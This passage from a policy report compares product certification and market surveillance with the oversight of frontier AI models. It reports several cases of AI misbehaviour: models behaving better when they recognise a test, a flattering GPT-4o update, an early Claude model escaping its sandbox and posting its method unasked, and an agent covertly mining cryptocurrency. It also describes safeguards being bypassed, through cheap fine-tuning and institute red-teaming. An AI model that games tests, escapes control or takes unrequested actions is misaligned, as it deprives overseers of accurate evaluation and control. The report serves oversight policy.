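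A cap on such claims might be necessary to keep small assessors insured. It should not cover deliberate falsehoods, which many legal systems already exclude from contractual caps. Even then, the table shows why liability alone is not enough for catastrophic risks. No small assessor could pay anything near the €400 million at which the extra tests begin to pay for themselves, so someone else would have to require or fund them.

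## What happens when authorities check too little after approval?

A small assessor can't pay for a catastrophe, so the public needs some other check on its work. For ordinary products, EU law provides market surveillance, in which officials check goods already on sale, but they examine very few of them. Volkswagen sold millions of cars that passed the approval test but polluted heavily on the road, and it took a small team of American researchers to measure the difference. AI models are harder to supervise because developers keep changing them after release, though it helps that a developer can switch off a model on its own servers within a day.

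### How officials check products already on sale

Market surveillance checks products already on sale, so it can catch what approval misses, such as a factory that no longer follows the approved design, a false self-declaration, a fault that appears only after years of use, or a careless notified body. A French regulator's inspection exposed the problem with PIP's breast implants after the certifier's audits had missed it.

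Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which has applied since July 2021, sets out the powers that every national authority must have. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, demand technical documents, take a product apart and examine its software. They can also buy samples under a false identity. Celotex prepared a special sample for its fire test, which a manufacturer can't do when it doesn't know who the buyer is.

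Authorities are supposed to choose their targets by risk, using complaints, past offences and the seriousness of the hazard. Most checks begin with paperwork, and only some lead to laboratory tests. The authority must take due account of a certificate from an accredited body, but it may still find the product unsafe. Unless the danger is urgent, the company gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority orders a withdrawal or recall. If the risk is serious, the authority sends an alert through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid warning system, so that other countries can act too.

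### How few products they reach

Authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. But the share of imports checked at the border fell. Ashton reports that customs officers checked 203 of every million imports for product compliance in 2022, 124 in 2023 and 82 in 2024, because the number of shipments grew so fast. Low-value parcels sent to the EU rose from 1.4 billion to 4.6 billion over those years.

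At 82 checks per million, an import has about one chance in 12,000 of being checked. If customs chose at random, a seller that sent 1,000 separate parcels would have an 8% chance that officers opened even one:

1 − (1 − 0.000082)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.08

To make cheating unprofitable, the fine for each bad parcel found would then have to be about 12,000 times the profit from breaking the rules. Customs officers do not choose parcels at random, so a known offender runs a higher risk than this, and a new seller probably runs a lower one.

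Authorities are also short of staff. BEUC's *Towards the European Product Act* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer groups, reports that national authorities themselves complain of too few people, too little equipment and expertise, and too many products.

Many products sold online fail when authorities or consumer groups check them. Ashton reports that 55% of the toys and small electronic devices checked from four large online marketplaces in spring 2025 broke some rule, and that laboratories found 84% of the products they tested to be dangerous. *Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026) gives failure rates of 65% for cosmetics and 60% for protective equipment bought online from outside the EU in 2025. Consumer groups in France, Denmark and Germany tested 81 products from the online marketplaces Temu and Shein, and 59 failed (Soares, 2026, *Black Friday Comes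 With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny*).

These figures don't measure the failure rate of all products in Europe, because inspectors chose products they expected to fail. Suppose they examine the most suspicious 1% of products and half of those fail, while only 5% of the rest would. They would report a failure rate of 50% when the true rate was under 6%. The laboratory figure of 84% is probably higher than the overall 55% for the same reason, if officials sent the worst-looking items for testing. Targeted checks help authorities find dangerous goods, but they are a poor way to estimate how many there are or whether the number is rising. Safety Gate alerts have the same limitation. Authorities sent 4,671 in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022, and the increase could come from worse products, more checks or both.

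The EU's 2026 product safety sweep checked labelling in online listings. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that authorities looked at nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. They found that 58% identified the product, its manufacturer and a responsible person in the EU, and they sent marketplaces 560 orders about the rest. Because the sweep checked only labelling, its results don't show which products were safe. A cot with a complete listing may still trap a baby's head. A missing address does, however, make it harder for officials to find someone to recall a product.

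Removal doesn't always last, either. Ashton reports that six products from the previous year's sweep reappeared after large platforms took them down. In November 2026, the Commission provisionally found that Temu often punished only one of a seller's stores while the seller kept trading through others. Temu disputes the findings.

### Volkswagen: a car that recognised its test

European carmakers choose a national authority to approve each new model, and the approval is valid across the EU. Until 2017, a model passed its emissions test on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds that engineers across the industry knew. EU law had banned "defeat devices", software or parts that weaken emission controls outside the test, since 2007. The standard test could not reveal these devices by itself, but a European Parliament inquiry later found that approval authorities and their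 testing laboratories had not run other tests to look for them.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests by monitoring the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Steering was a clue because a car being tested on rollers turns its wheels without anyone steering. The software kept nitrogen oxide emissions low when the readings matched a test and let them rise otherwise. Volkswagen installed it in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide.

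The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars built to stricter American limits were clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them around California in 2013. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed emissions tests on rollers in a state laboratory.

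Volkswagen blamed the gap on technical faults for more than a year, and the gap alone did not prove fraud. The company recalled its American cars in December 2014 to update the software. California's regulator retested them the following spring and found the emissions still too high. Officials then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the high emissions, and in September 2015 it admitted what it had done.

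Both layers of European oversight had failed. Approval authorities relied on a predictable test. By 2011 the Commission's own research centre had measured diesel cars emitting well above the limits on the road, but nobody responsible for checking cars after approval followed up the findings, even though they were public. The discovery was also partly luck, because the researchers chose the right cars while looking for something else.

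The EU fixed each layer separately. From September 2017, new car models also had to pass an emissions test on the road. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, then made checks after approval compulsory. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there in the previous year. A country with 2.8 million registrations, roughly Germany's level, must test at least 70. The Commission can test cars itself, order a recall across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Manufacturers must also supply the data that independent testers need.

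Seventy tests can cover many cars. All cars of one type run the same software, so one well-chosen test can reveal a fault shared by a million of them. Random parcels from thousands of sellers don't share faults in this way, and AI models are much more like the cars.

### The delayed European Product Act

The Commission planned to propose a wider reform, the European Product Act, in the third quarter of 2026, but by early September the expected date was 6 October. The Commission proposed its changes to standard-setting that month, but on 25 November Soares described the Act itself as delayed and gave no new date. A draft that Euronews obtained and the Commission's earlier plans indicate the Act's likely contents, but either may change.

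Under the draft, as Tanti summarises it, every imported product would need an EU-established company responsible for it. Marketplaces would have to check that a product has a digital passport (an electronic record of its identity and compliance) or another record of who is responsible. They would also have to stop an illegal product from reappearing, and could become liable for it if they failed. Importers would pay the new surveillance fee, at a lower rate for bulk shipments than for single parcels.

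The European Commission is also considering changes to certification, and its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on a new legislative framework* lists compulsory accreditation of notified bodies among the options. Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden want accreditation to be compulsory, with rare exceptions. Their *Non-paper of FI, NL, PT, SE on the upcoming European Product Act* (2026) argues that the present exceptions have produced notified bodies of uneven quality and that tighter rules would stop companies and notified bodies "shopping around". The burden would fall on the minority of notified bodies that governments designated without accreditation, and their accredited competitors would have reason to welcome the change.

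BEUC wants marketplaces to be liable and the EU to have its own powers to inspect and penalise. It also asks for more public money for consumer organisations, which would help its members. Manufacturers agree that enforcement is weak but disagree that they need more rules. *The European Product Act* (2026), by Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, calls for stronger enforcement instead of new duties for companies that already comply. Orgalim's members compete with cheap imports, so they gain if inspectors concentrate on those. Orgalim also wants legislators to check that there are enough notified bodies before setting a deadline for using one, which is sensible whoever benefits.

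CEN and CENELEC, the standards organisations, want to keep the law on standards separate from the law on market surveillance. They also want harmonised standards, which they write, to remain the preferred technical tool and the basis for accrediting certifiers.

Manufacturers' associations and some governments, including France's, support a surveillance authority at EU level. The four governments behind the non-paper are more cautious, and ask for its mandate and funding to be clearly set out so that it doesn't duplicate national work. Such an authority would help most with products sold in identical form across the EU, because 27 national investigations would repeat the same work.

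### AI models that change after their assessment

A certified boiler changes only through wear and repairs after it leaves the factory, but an AI developer can retrain a model, rewrite its hidden instructions, loosen a filter or connect it to new tools, often without changing the product's name.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's own tests had looked good, although some of its testers had felt something was off. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April. An outside report on the earlier version would have been accurate, but it would not have helped anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend because it would not have covered the update.

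An AI product can become unsafe after approval even if its underlying model stays the same. When xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, the company traced them to altered instructions that had been active for 16 hours, not to the model. If the developer lets customers retrain a model, they can also undo its safeguards by training it on their own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

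Giving a model new tools may matter more than either. A chatbot that can only write may describe how to break into a company's network, but the same model with a command line and a list of passwords might do it. An evaluator who tested only the chatbot has little basis for vouching for the model with those tools.

EU product law has a rule that could fit. The Commission told Parliament that a modified product should count as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. The four governments want the Act to spell out which parts of a modified product, including one with software, need reassessment. The AI Act already requires a fresh assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, unless the provider described the changes and had them assessed in advance.

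The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models leaves the developer to judge first whether its risk report needs updating. A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think the old conclusions no longer hold, for example because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least every six months. That is better than a certificate that lasts ten years, but a developer that changes its product every two weeks would release about a dozen more versions in that time. Not every small change needs a full review, but a short, fixed set of tests after each change would at least show which ones do.

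### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because it has learned from text what a test looks like. An invented company, an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave and a tidy set of files are all clues that it is being tested.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, against 92% for the human comparison group. This shows that models could tell the difference when asked, but not that they would act on it.

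Developers' system cards come closer to answering that question. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some cases. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research, an outside British organisation that tests models for deception, found no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results would reveal little about its alignment without substantial further work.

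A simple calculation shows how far this can distort a result. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that otherwise it behaves as it would in real use. Then:

rate of misconduct in the test = (1 − share of tests recognised) × rate in real use

If the model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, the assessor will measure a rate of 1%. The assessor could correct for this if it knew the 80% figure, but the model's remarks give only a minimum, since it may recognise a test without saying so. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only measure the 1% more precisely.

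Observing an AI model in real work is the equivalent of driving the car on the road. Developers can examine records of ordinary use, with protection for users' privacy, and compare the rate of misconduct with the rate in tests. Outside assessors seldom have those records. They can open ordinary accounts and give the model realistic jobs, as a surveillance officer buys a toy under a false name, but the safeguards on a public account will hide some of the model's dangerous knowledge. The results are also harder to interpret than a reading from a measuring device in a car's boot, because someone must decide whether an AI agent's odd choice in a real project was misconduct or a mistake.

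### Escapes and the duty to report them

Some failures in 2026 came to light only because developers chose to describe them. In April, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which recounts a test of an early version. A researcher had told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and send a message. It found a way onto the internet, and the researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. The model had also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The posts are more troubling than the escape because nobody had asked for them.

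A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba described a case with no such instruction in a technical report on its ROME agent. The report drew wide attention in early 2026. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team found out from firewall alarms and at first suspected an ordinary security breach. The agent's evaluations had not revealed the behaviour.

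Incident-reporting laws might miss both. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model escaping control counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report. Signatories to the EU's Code have between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. They must report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own parameters, within five days.

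The definitions are narrow because developers who had to report every strange result from a stress test might run fewer tests, and officials would receive more reports than they could handle. But a near miss is often the least harmful warning available. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, usually with some protection for the person who reports. A duty to report confidentially any unplanned action by a model outside its test environment would cover the unrequested posts and the cryptocurrency mining, but not the thousands of tests that go as planned.

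### Who can retest a model and order its withdrawal?

An official can retest a hosted model once and learn how it behaves for millions of users, provided that they all get the same version and settings. Anyone with an account can run such a test without warning the developer, if the developer's terms allow it. It is harder to test the model without its public safeguards and to make the developer act on the result.

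Under the Code of Practice, signatories must normally give some independent evaluators free access to their released models, including versions with fewer safeguards, and must not sue them for testing in good faith. However, the developer chooses those evaluators using its own published criteria, so it knows who they are.

| Who | Can it retest a released model without notice? | Can it order the model's withdrawal? |
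|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | The public version; deeper access takes a formal request | Yes, in the EU |
| National authorities in the EU, for high-risk AI systems | Yes, once those rules apply | Yes |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The public version; more if the developer agrees | No |
| California and Illinois | Neither state's AI safety law provides for it | No express power; both rely on penalties |
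| UK AI Security Institute | The public version; more if the developer agrees | No |
| Independent researchers | The public version, within the developer's terms | No |

The Commission is therefore the only authority in the table that can order a general-purpose model off a market. To look inside a model, it must explain its request and set a deadline, so the developer knows a test is coming. The AI Act does give the AI Office the powers of a surveillance authority over a finished system, such as a chatbot, when the same developer made both the system and its underlying model. Those powers should include buying access under a false identity, but only to check compliance with the duties that apply to that system.

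Other authorities can sometimes stop a model on different grounds. Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in 2023 over its handling of personal data. The intervention took effect quickly, but a privacy regulator has no particular reason to know whether a model can help build a weapon.

American officials have less leverage over AI developers than California's regulator had over Volkswagen. The regulator's retest mattered because Volkswagen needed approval for the following year's cars. An AI developer needs no approval for its next model, so an agency that found a dangerous difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use would have no approval to withhold. It could publish the finding, ask for a correction, or seek a penalty if the developer had broken its own framework.

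Officials could retest a model with downloadable parameters as often as they liked, without permission and with no chance that the developer had prepared a special version. Yet even the Commission's order would have little effect on such a model. Officials could make the developer stop distributing it, but copies already on other people's computers would keep working, including any with the safeguards removed.

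## When does a regulator come to depend on private assessors?

Market surveillance reaches so few products that officials mostly rely on what certifiers and other assessors tell them. That is reasonable as long as the regulator can overrule or replace an assessor. A regulator can lose that ability in three ways. Its staff may lack the expertise to question a report. It may have nobody to take over the work of an assessor it removes. Or the law may not let it examine the evidence for a certificate.

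Each problem needs its own remedy. Hiring engineers will help an agency understand more of what it reads, but it won't create a second certifier or give the engineers a right to see the test data.

### Medical devices: too few notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required every notified body to reapply for designation under stricter rules. MedTech Europe counted 59 notified bodies for medical devices in 2018. Only 18 held a designation under the new regulation in 2020, and 25 in 2021, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association. These few bodies had to issue new certificates for devices already in use across Europe.

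*Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that more than 17,000 old certificates would expire by the end of 2024. Figures in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission paid for, show that this deadline was unrealistic. Notified bodies issued 921 certificates under the new regulation between April and October 2022. At that pace, issuing 17,000 would have taken more than nine years. They later worked much faster, but had issued only about 10,500 by October 2024. The comparison is rough because one old certificate doesn't always need one replacement.

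Legislators postponed the regulation's start by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. Certificates issued under the old system were then due to lapse by May 2024 at the latest. In March 2023 legislators extended them to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others, provided that the manufacturer applied for a new certificate in time. Diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation, got extensions in 2022 and 2024. Hospitals kept their supplies, but many devices stayed on sale under certificates from a system that legislators had replaced because it was too weak.

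A government that discovered a badly run notified body during those years had good reason to hesitate before closing it. Half of Team-NB's 41 members had issued 68 certificates or fewer by the end of 2025, while two had issued more than 1,000 each. The small bodies could hardly have taken on a large one's clients, and many would not have been allowed to, because each body may assess only the types of device in its designation. In the Austrian institute's survey, a device falling outside the body's designation was the most common reason for refusing an application, at 30% of the reasons given.

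The shortage of notified bodies explains only part of the delay. By February 2026 there were 52, and only 14 said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. Notified bodies have an interest in blaming manufacturers, but other evidence also suggests that capacity is no longer the main problem. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that notified bodies had cut staff because they had less work. Even so, of the notified bodies that had issued a certificate covering both a quality system and a product, about nine in ten said it took more than a year from signing the contract.

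In December 2025 the Commission proposed ending the five-year limit on certificates and replacing full renewals with periodic reviews matched to the device's risk. That would free assessors to work on new products. But manufacturers would no longer have a fixed date by which they must show again that their devices comply, so a lot would depend on how thorough the reviews were.

### The 737 MAX: a regulator that did not understand the software

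The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, but it lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing employees were among those who confirmed that the 737 MAX design met FAA rules. The case shows what happens when a regulator delegates work that its own staff can no longer follow, but it doesn't show how outside certifiers behave, because the Boeing employees were much less independent than a notified body.

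Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had reacted to readings from a single faulty sensor.

The FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities to review its approval of the 737 MAX's flight control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it to act at low speed as well, which made it much more aggressive. The panel's chair asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with the side effects of this change. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists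 to the new design, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet both the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. An official who checked only whether each required step had taken place would have found little wrong.

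AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that the amount of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved. The panel's chair also pointed out that before the crashes, US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years under the same system. Delegation then failed on a new piece of software that interacted with the rest of the aircraft in ways the old rules did not cover.

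Expertise also doesn't help if managers ignore it. An investigation by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). According to AirInsight, it also found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had in several cases failed to pass on important safety information.

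Even direct testing by the regulator did not guarantee independence. After the crashes, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

### Fiat: an approval that Germany could not withdraw

The FAA had ample legal power, and it grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. European car regulators lacked comparable power. In 2016 German officials tested a Fiat 500X and suspected that its exhaust controls switched off after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official emissions test, which lasted about 20. Fiat Chrysler denied breaking the rules.

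Italy had approved the car and defended its decision. Germany had the engineers and the measurements, but it could not withdraw Italy's approval, so it asked the Commission to mediate. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy in May 2017. The EU's later rules on vehicle approval closed much of this gap by letting the Commission test cars and order recalls itself.

### What AI regulators can do with a report

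Few organisations can test the most capable AI models for serious risks, and those that can, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, mostly specialise. An agency that lost confidence in one of them would have few alternatives, and a replacement would need time to learn the developer's systems and earn the developer's trust. The EU's Code of Practice allows for this scarcity by excusing developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

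The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the agencies that supervise general-purpose models, but much of its expertise has to come from outside. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also had to promote European AI and write guidance. That year it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, with lots covering risks such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

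Contractors can supply skills faster than a civil service can recruit them, but someone at the AI Office must still judge the quality of their work. The AI Act requires the experts who evaluate models for the Commission to be independent of every AI provider. This rule is sound, but it excludes many of the most experienced people, who gained their experience working for developers.

The notified bodies for high-risk AI systems have not yet faced their first deadline, and demand for them will stay low as long as most providers may assess their own systems. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) call for compulsory independent audits in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*. Two of them work for a TÜV company that could sell such audits, though most are academics.

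Their proposal would risk repeating the medical-device shortage if it took effect before there were enough assessors. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI Act supervisory authorities, including the ones that designate notified bodies. Demand will also be uneven, because the notified bodies that will check the AI in medical devices already take more than a year to issue many certificates.

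Illinois officials may have too little information to question an auditor. The General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency and attorney general a right to request the audit report, but the developer may redact that copy too. According to *AI Audits*, a 2025 policy memo, an earlier Illinois bill would have let the attorney general see the unredacted report and ask a court to order a developer to comply.

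The final Act exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted report that the state holds. Legislators therefore expected that officials might obtain one, perhaps because a developer volunteers it or because the attorney general sues. Officials also have sources besides the auditor, since developers must regularly send the agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally and may not punish safety staff who tell the state about a serious danger.

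The Illinois agency could afford to build some expertise because large developers must share the cost of administering the Act, but the Act does not require it to spend that money on people who can test a model. If the agency found a serious fault, it would still have to persuade the attorney general to act.

Before approving applicants as verification organisations, California's Government Operations Agency will have to judge whether their test methods are sound, so it will need technical staff or advisers from the start. But SB 813 leaves open whether the agency will see the reports those organisations later write, and under AB 1405 the auditor reports to its client. California could therefore learn very little about what its auditors find.

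### What the public institutes test themselves

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build the expertise these agencies lack. It reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and found a way past the safeguards of every system it attacked. It could also measure progress in safeguards against biological misuse, which took experts about ten minutes to bypass in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

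In 2025 the American counterpart, CAISI, found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. By combining the flaws with a trick that redirected the agent, an attacker could have taken over the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing its cooperation, because anyone can download them.

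Both institutes can therefore question a private assessor's report and can sometimes repeat the work. But they lack legal power, so they can test unreleased models only when developers let them. The table shows that the abilities that keep a regulator independent of private assessors are unevenly spread.

| Public body | Can its own staff question a report? | Could it turn to another assessor? | Can it get the evidence behind a report? |
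|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Partly, with outside experts | Yes, but few are qualified and independent | Yes, by formal request |
| Illinois agency and attorney general | The law requires no technical staff | No, the developer picks the auditor | No express right to the unredacted report |
| California Government Operations Agency | It must at least judge auditors' methods | It can approve others, but developers choose | No routine access |
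| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | It can run many tests itself | Only if the developer agrees |
| US CAISI | Yes | It can run many tests itself | Only if the developer agrees |

Within one country, separate agencies can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If CAISI's testers could read an Illinois audit report in full, they might notice something the auditor overlooked. Neither the Illinois Act nor the White House Accord provides for this access.

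### The argument for public auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for deciding which audits a government should carry out itself. The paper compares nine oversight systems, mostly American, including those for aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software, company accounts and radio devices. Public bodies did more of the auditing where mistakes could badly harm outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where the evidence was sensitive. The paper calls these four conditions together "criticality".

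The method has three steps. A government first asks how critical a particular audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. For less critical audits, the government then asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most cheaply. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits and little secret information. Finally, the government matches each task to a suitable auditor. One audit may involve several auditors, since designing a test, collecting the evidence and judging it are separate jobs.

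For AI, this means that private firms under public supervision could review a developer's risk management, most of its security, and its models' scores on standard tests that need only ordinary access. Public bodies would take part directly in catastrophic-risk tests that require deeper access, such as measuring how much information about nerve agents a model can provide once its refusals have been removed, because a private tester's notes from that work could help someone build a weapon.

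The number of people this would take is much less certain. Stein and colleagues scaled the number of auditing staff in each field to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Field of US oversight | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
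| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The paper concludes that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of auditors if AI proves as critical as aviation or nuclear power. It calls these figures rough first estimates, and the table supports that description, with results ranging from under 30 auditors to 2,000 depending on the field. Scaling by revenue is also doubtful, because the estimate would double if developers doubled their sales of the same models, even though the testers would have no more models to examine.

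Counting the work directly gives a more useful figure. The paper assumes that a difficult audit could need up to a dozen people for a single threat. Suppose that a public body examines each of the six companies in the White House Accord for four threats a year, and each examination takes a team of 12 three months:

6 companies × 4 threats × 12 people × 0.25 years = 72 person-years

The regulator would need about 72 full-time testers, or 144 if it examined each company twice a year, plus managers and support staff. Those are large teams for a new agency, but Britain's institute is already about that size.

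A more basic limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the case studies record who does the auditing in each industry, not whether it works. Aviation is one of the paper's main examples of heavy public involvement, with 1,800 staff, most of them technical, yet the FAA misunderstood MCAS. Having many public auditors does not help much if too few of them work on the new and dangerous part of the design.

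The conclusion also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. The paper scored each industry from 1 to 3 on seven factors, including the four that make up criticality. Accounting averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could average between 1.7 and 2.86, so someone who thinks the risks are modest could use the same method to justify leaving most of the work to private firms.

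### Can only private firms keep up?

Those who favour private assessors argue that governments can't hire or act fast enough. A public agency that pays civil-service salaries competes for researchers with some of the richest companies in the world, and the model it wanted to test may be out of date by the time it has approved a new post. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this argument in a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets". In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators.

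Stein and colleagues accept part of this. They describe public bodies' resources as inflexible and think competition between private firms could produce better test methods. But they expect an auditor chosen by its client to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again. A market of private regulators would face the same danger. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licences of lax regulators. To do that, the government needs enough expertise to recognise laxity and enough other regulators to take over the clients of those it removes. The record of notified bodies suggests that it may have neither.

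Britain's institute is the best evidence that governments can recruit AI safety experts. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute began testing models within months of its founding in 2023. But it had unusual political backing and freedom to set pay, so an emergency management agency in Illinois could not easily copy it.

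A new government can change the purpose of public testers, a problem private testers largely avoid. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and directed it towards national security and American competitiveness. CAISI still tests for hacking and biological weapons, but public testers may ignore risks that don't interest the government of the day. Private and donor-funded assessors can keep working on those risks, as long as developers give them access.

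The argument about speed is strongest for routine tests, which private firms can repeat every time a developer updates its model. It is weaker for tests of the most dangerous abilities, where there are few developers to examine and a missed fault could be catastrophic. In several industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies did this harder work first, used what they learned to write clearer rules, and later handed more of it to private auditors. Illinois is starting with private auditors, and its officials may never see enough of the evidence to learn from it.

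## Which safeguards could AI assessment adopt, and what would they cost?

Other industries have safeguards against most of these failures, but the AI market in which they would apply is unusually small. About six companies build the most capable American models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the non-profits and government institutes that specialise in assessing such models had only a few hundred full-time staff. There will soon be too few assessors for any safeguard that depends on a steady supply of new ones.

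Money is a smaller problem. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Two thorough audits a year for each of six developers would cost at least $12 million in total, or $2 million per company. A developer just at Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend at least 0.4% of its revenue.

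### Taking the choice and the fee away from the developer

A public body could keep a list of qualified assessors and assign them to developers by lottery, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient assessor, and assessors from losing a client for reporting bad news.

With so few assessors, the lottery may have few candidates. Suppose five organisations can test a model for biological risks, but one has a financial tie to the developer and two are busy. If the developer can veto one of the remaining two, it effectively chooses its own assessor. A developer should therefore have to show that an assessor has a conflict of interest before rejecting it, and someone else should rule on the objection.

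Assignment also slows assessment and sacrifices some expertise. The assigned team may not know the developer's tools, and it must pass security checks before seeing sensitive material. It may also have just tested a rival's model, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers worry about information leaking through shared auditors. Drawing the name several months before a planned release would avoid much of the delay but wouldn't resolve the worry about leaks.

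With a common fund, developers would no longer pay their assessors directly. They would pay a levy to a regulator or an independent administrator, which would pay the assessors at fixed rates. If the levy rose with revenue, the largest developers would contribute most and might expect some say in how the money was spent, so people from outside the industry would need to control the fund. Assessors would still depend on developers for access, as METR does now.

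The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for both ideas, though it tested them together with back-checks and higher fees. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on alternative ways of paying auditors, and they don't recommend a particular one. They wanted the field to make progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Under the White House Accord, each company is instead to hire its own auditor by 31 December.

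### Changing the team

Rotation limits how long an assessor can work for the same developer, so that the two don't become too comfortable with each other. The evidence that it helps is only suggestive. In the study of supplier factories, returning auditors reported fewer violations, but some of those factories may really have improved.

In a small market, rotating assessors also exposes each developer's secrets to more organisations. If three organisations can test models' hacking ability, and each serves two of the six developers for three years at a time, all three will have worked inside all six companies within nine years. Each rotation also removes the assessors who know the developer's earlier weaknesses.

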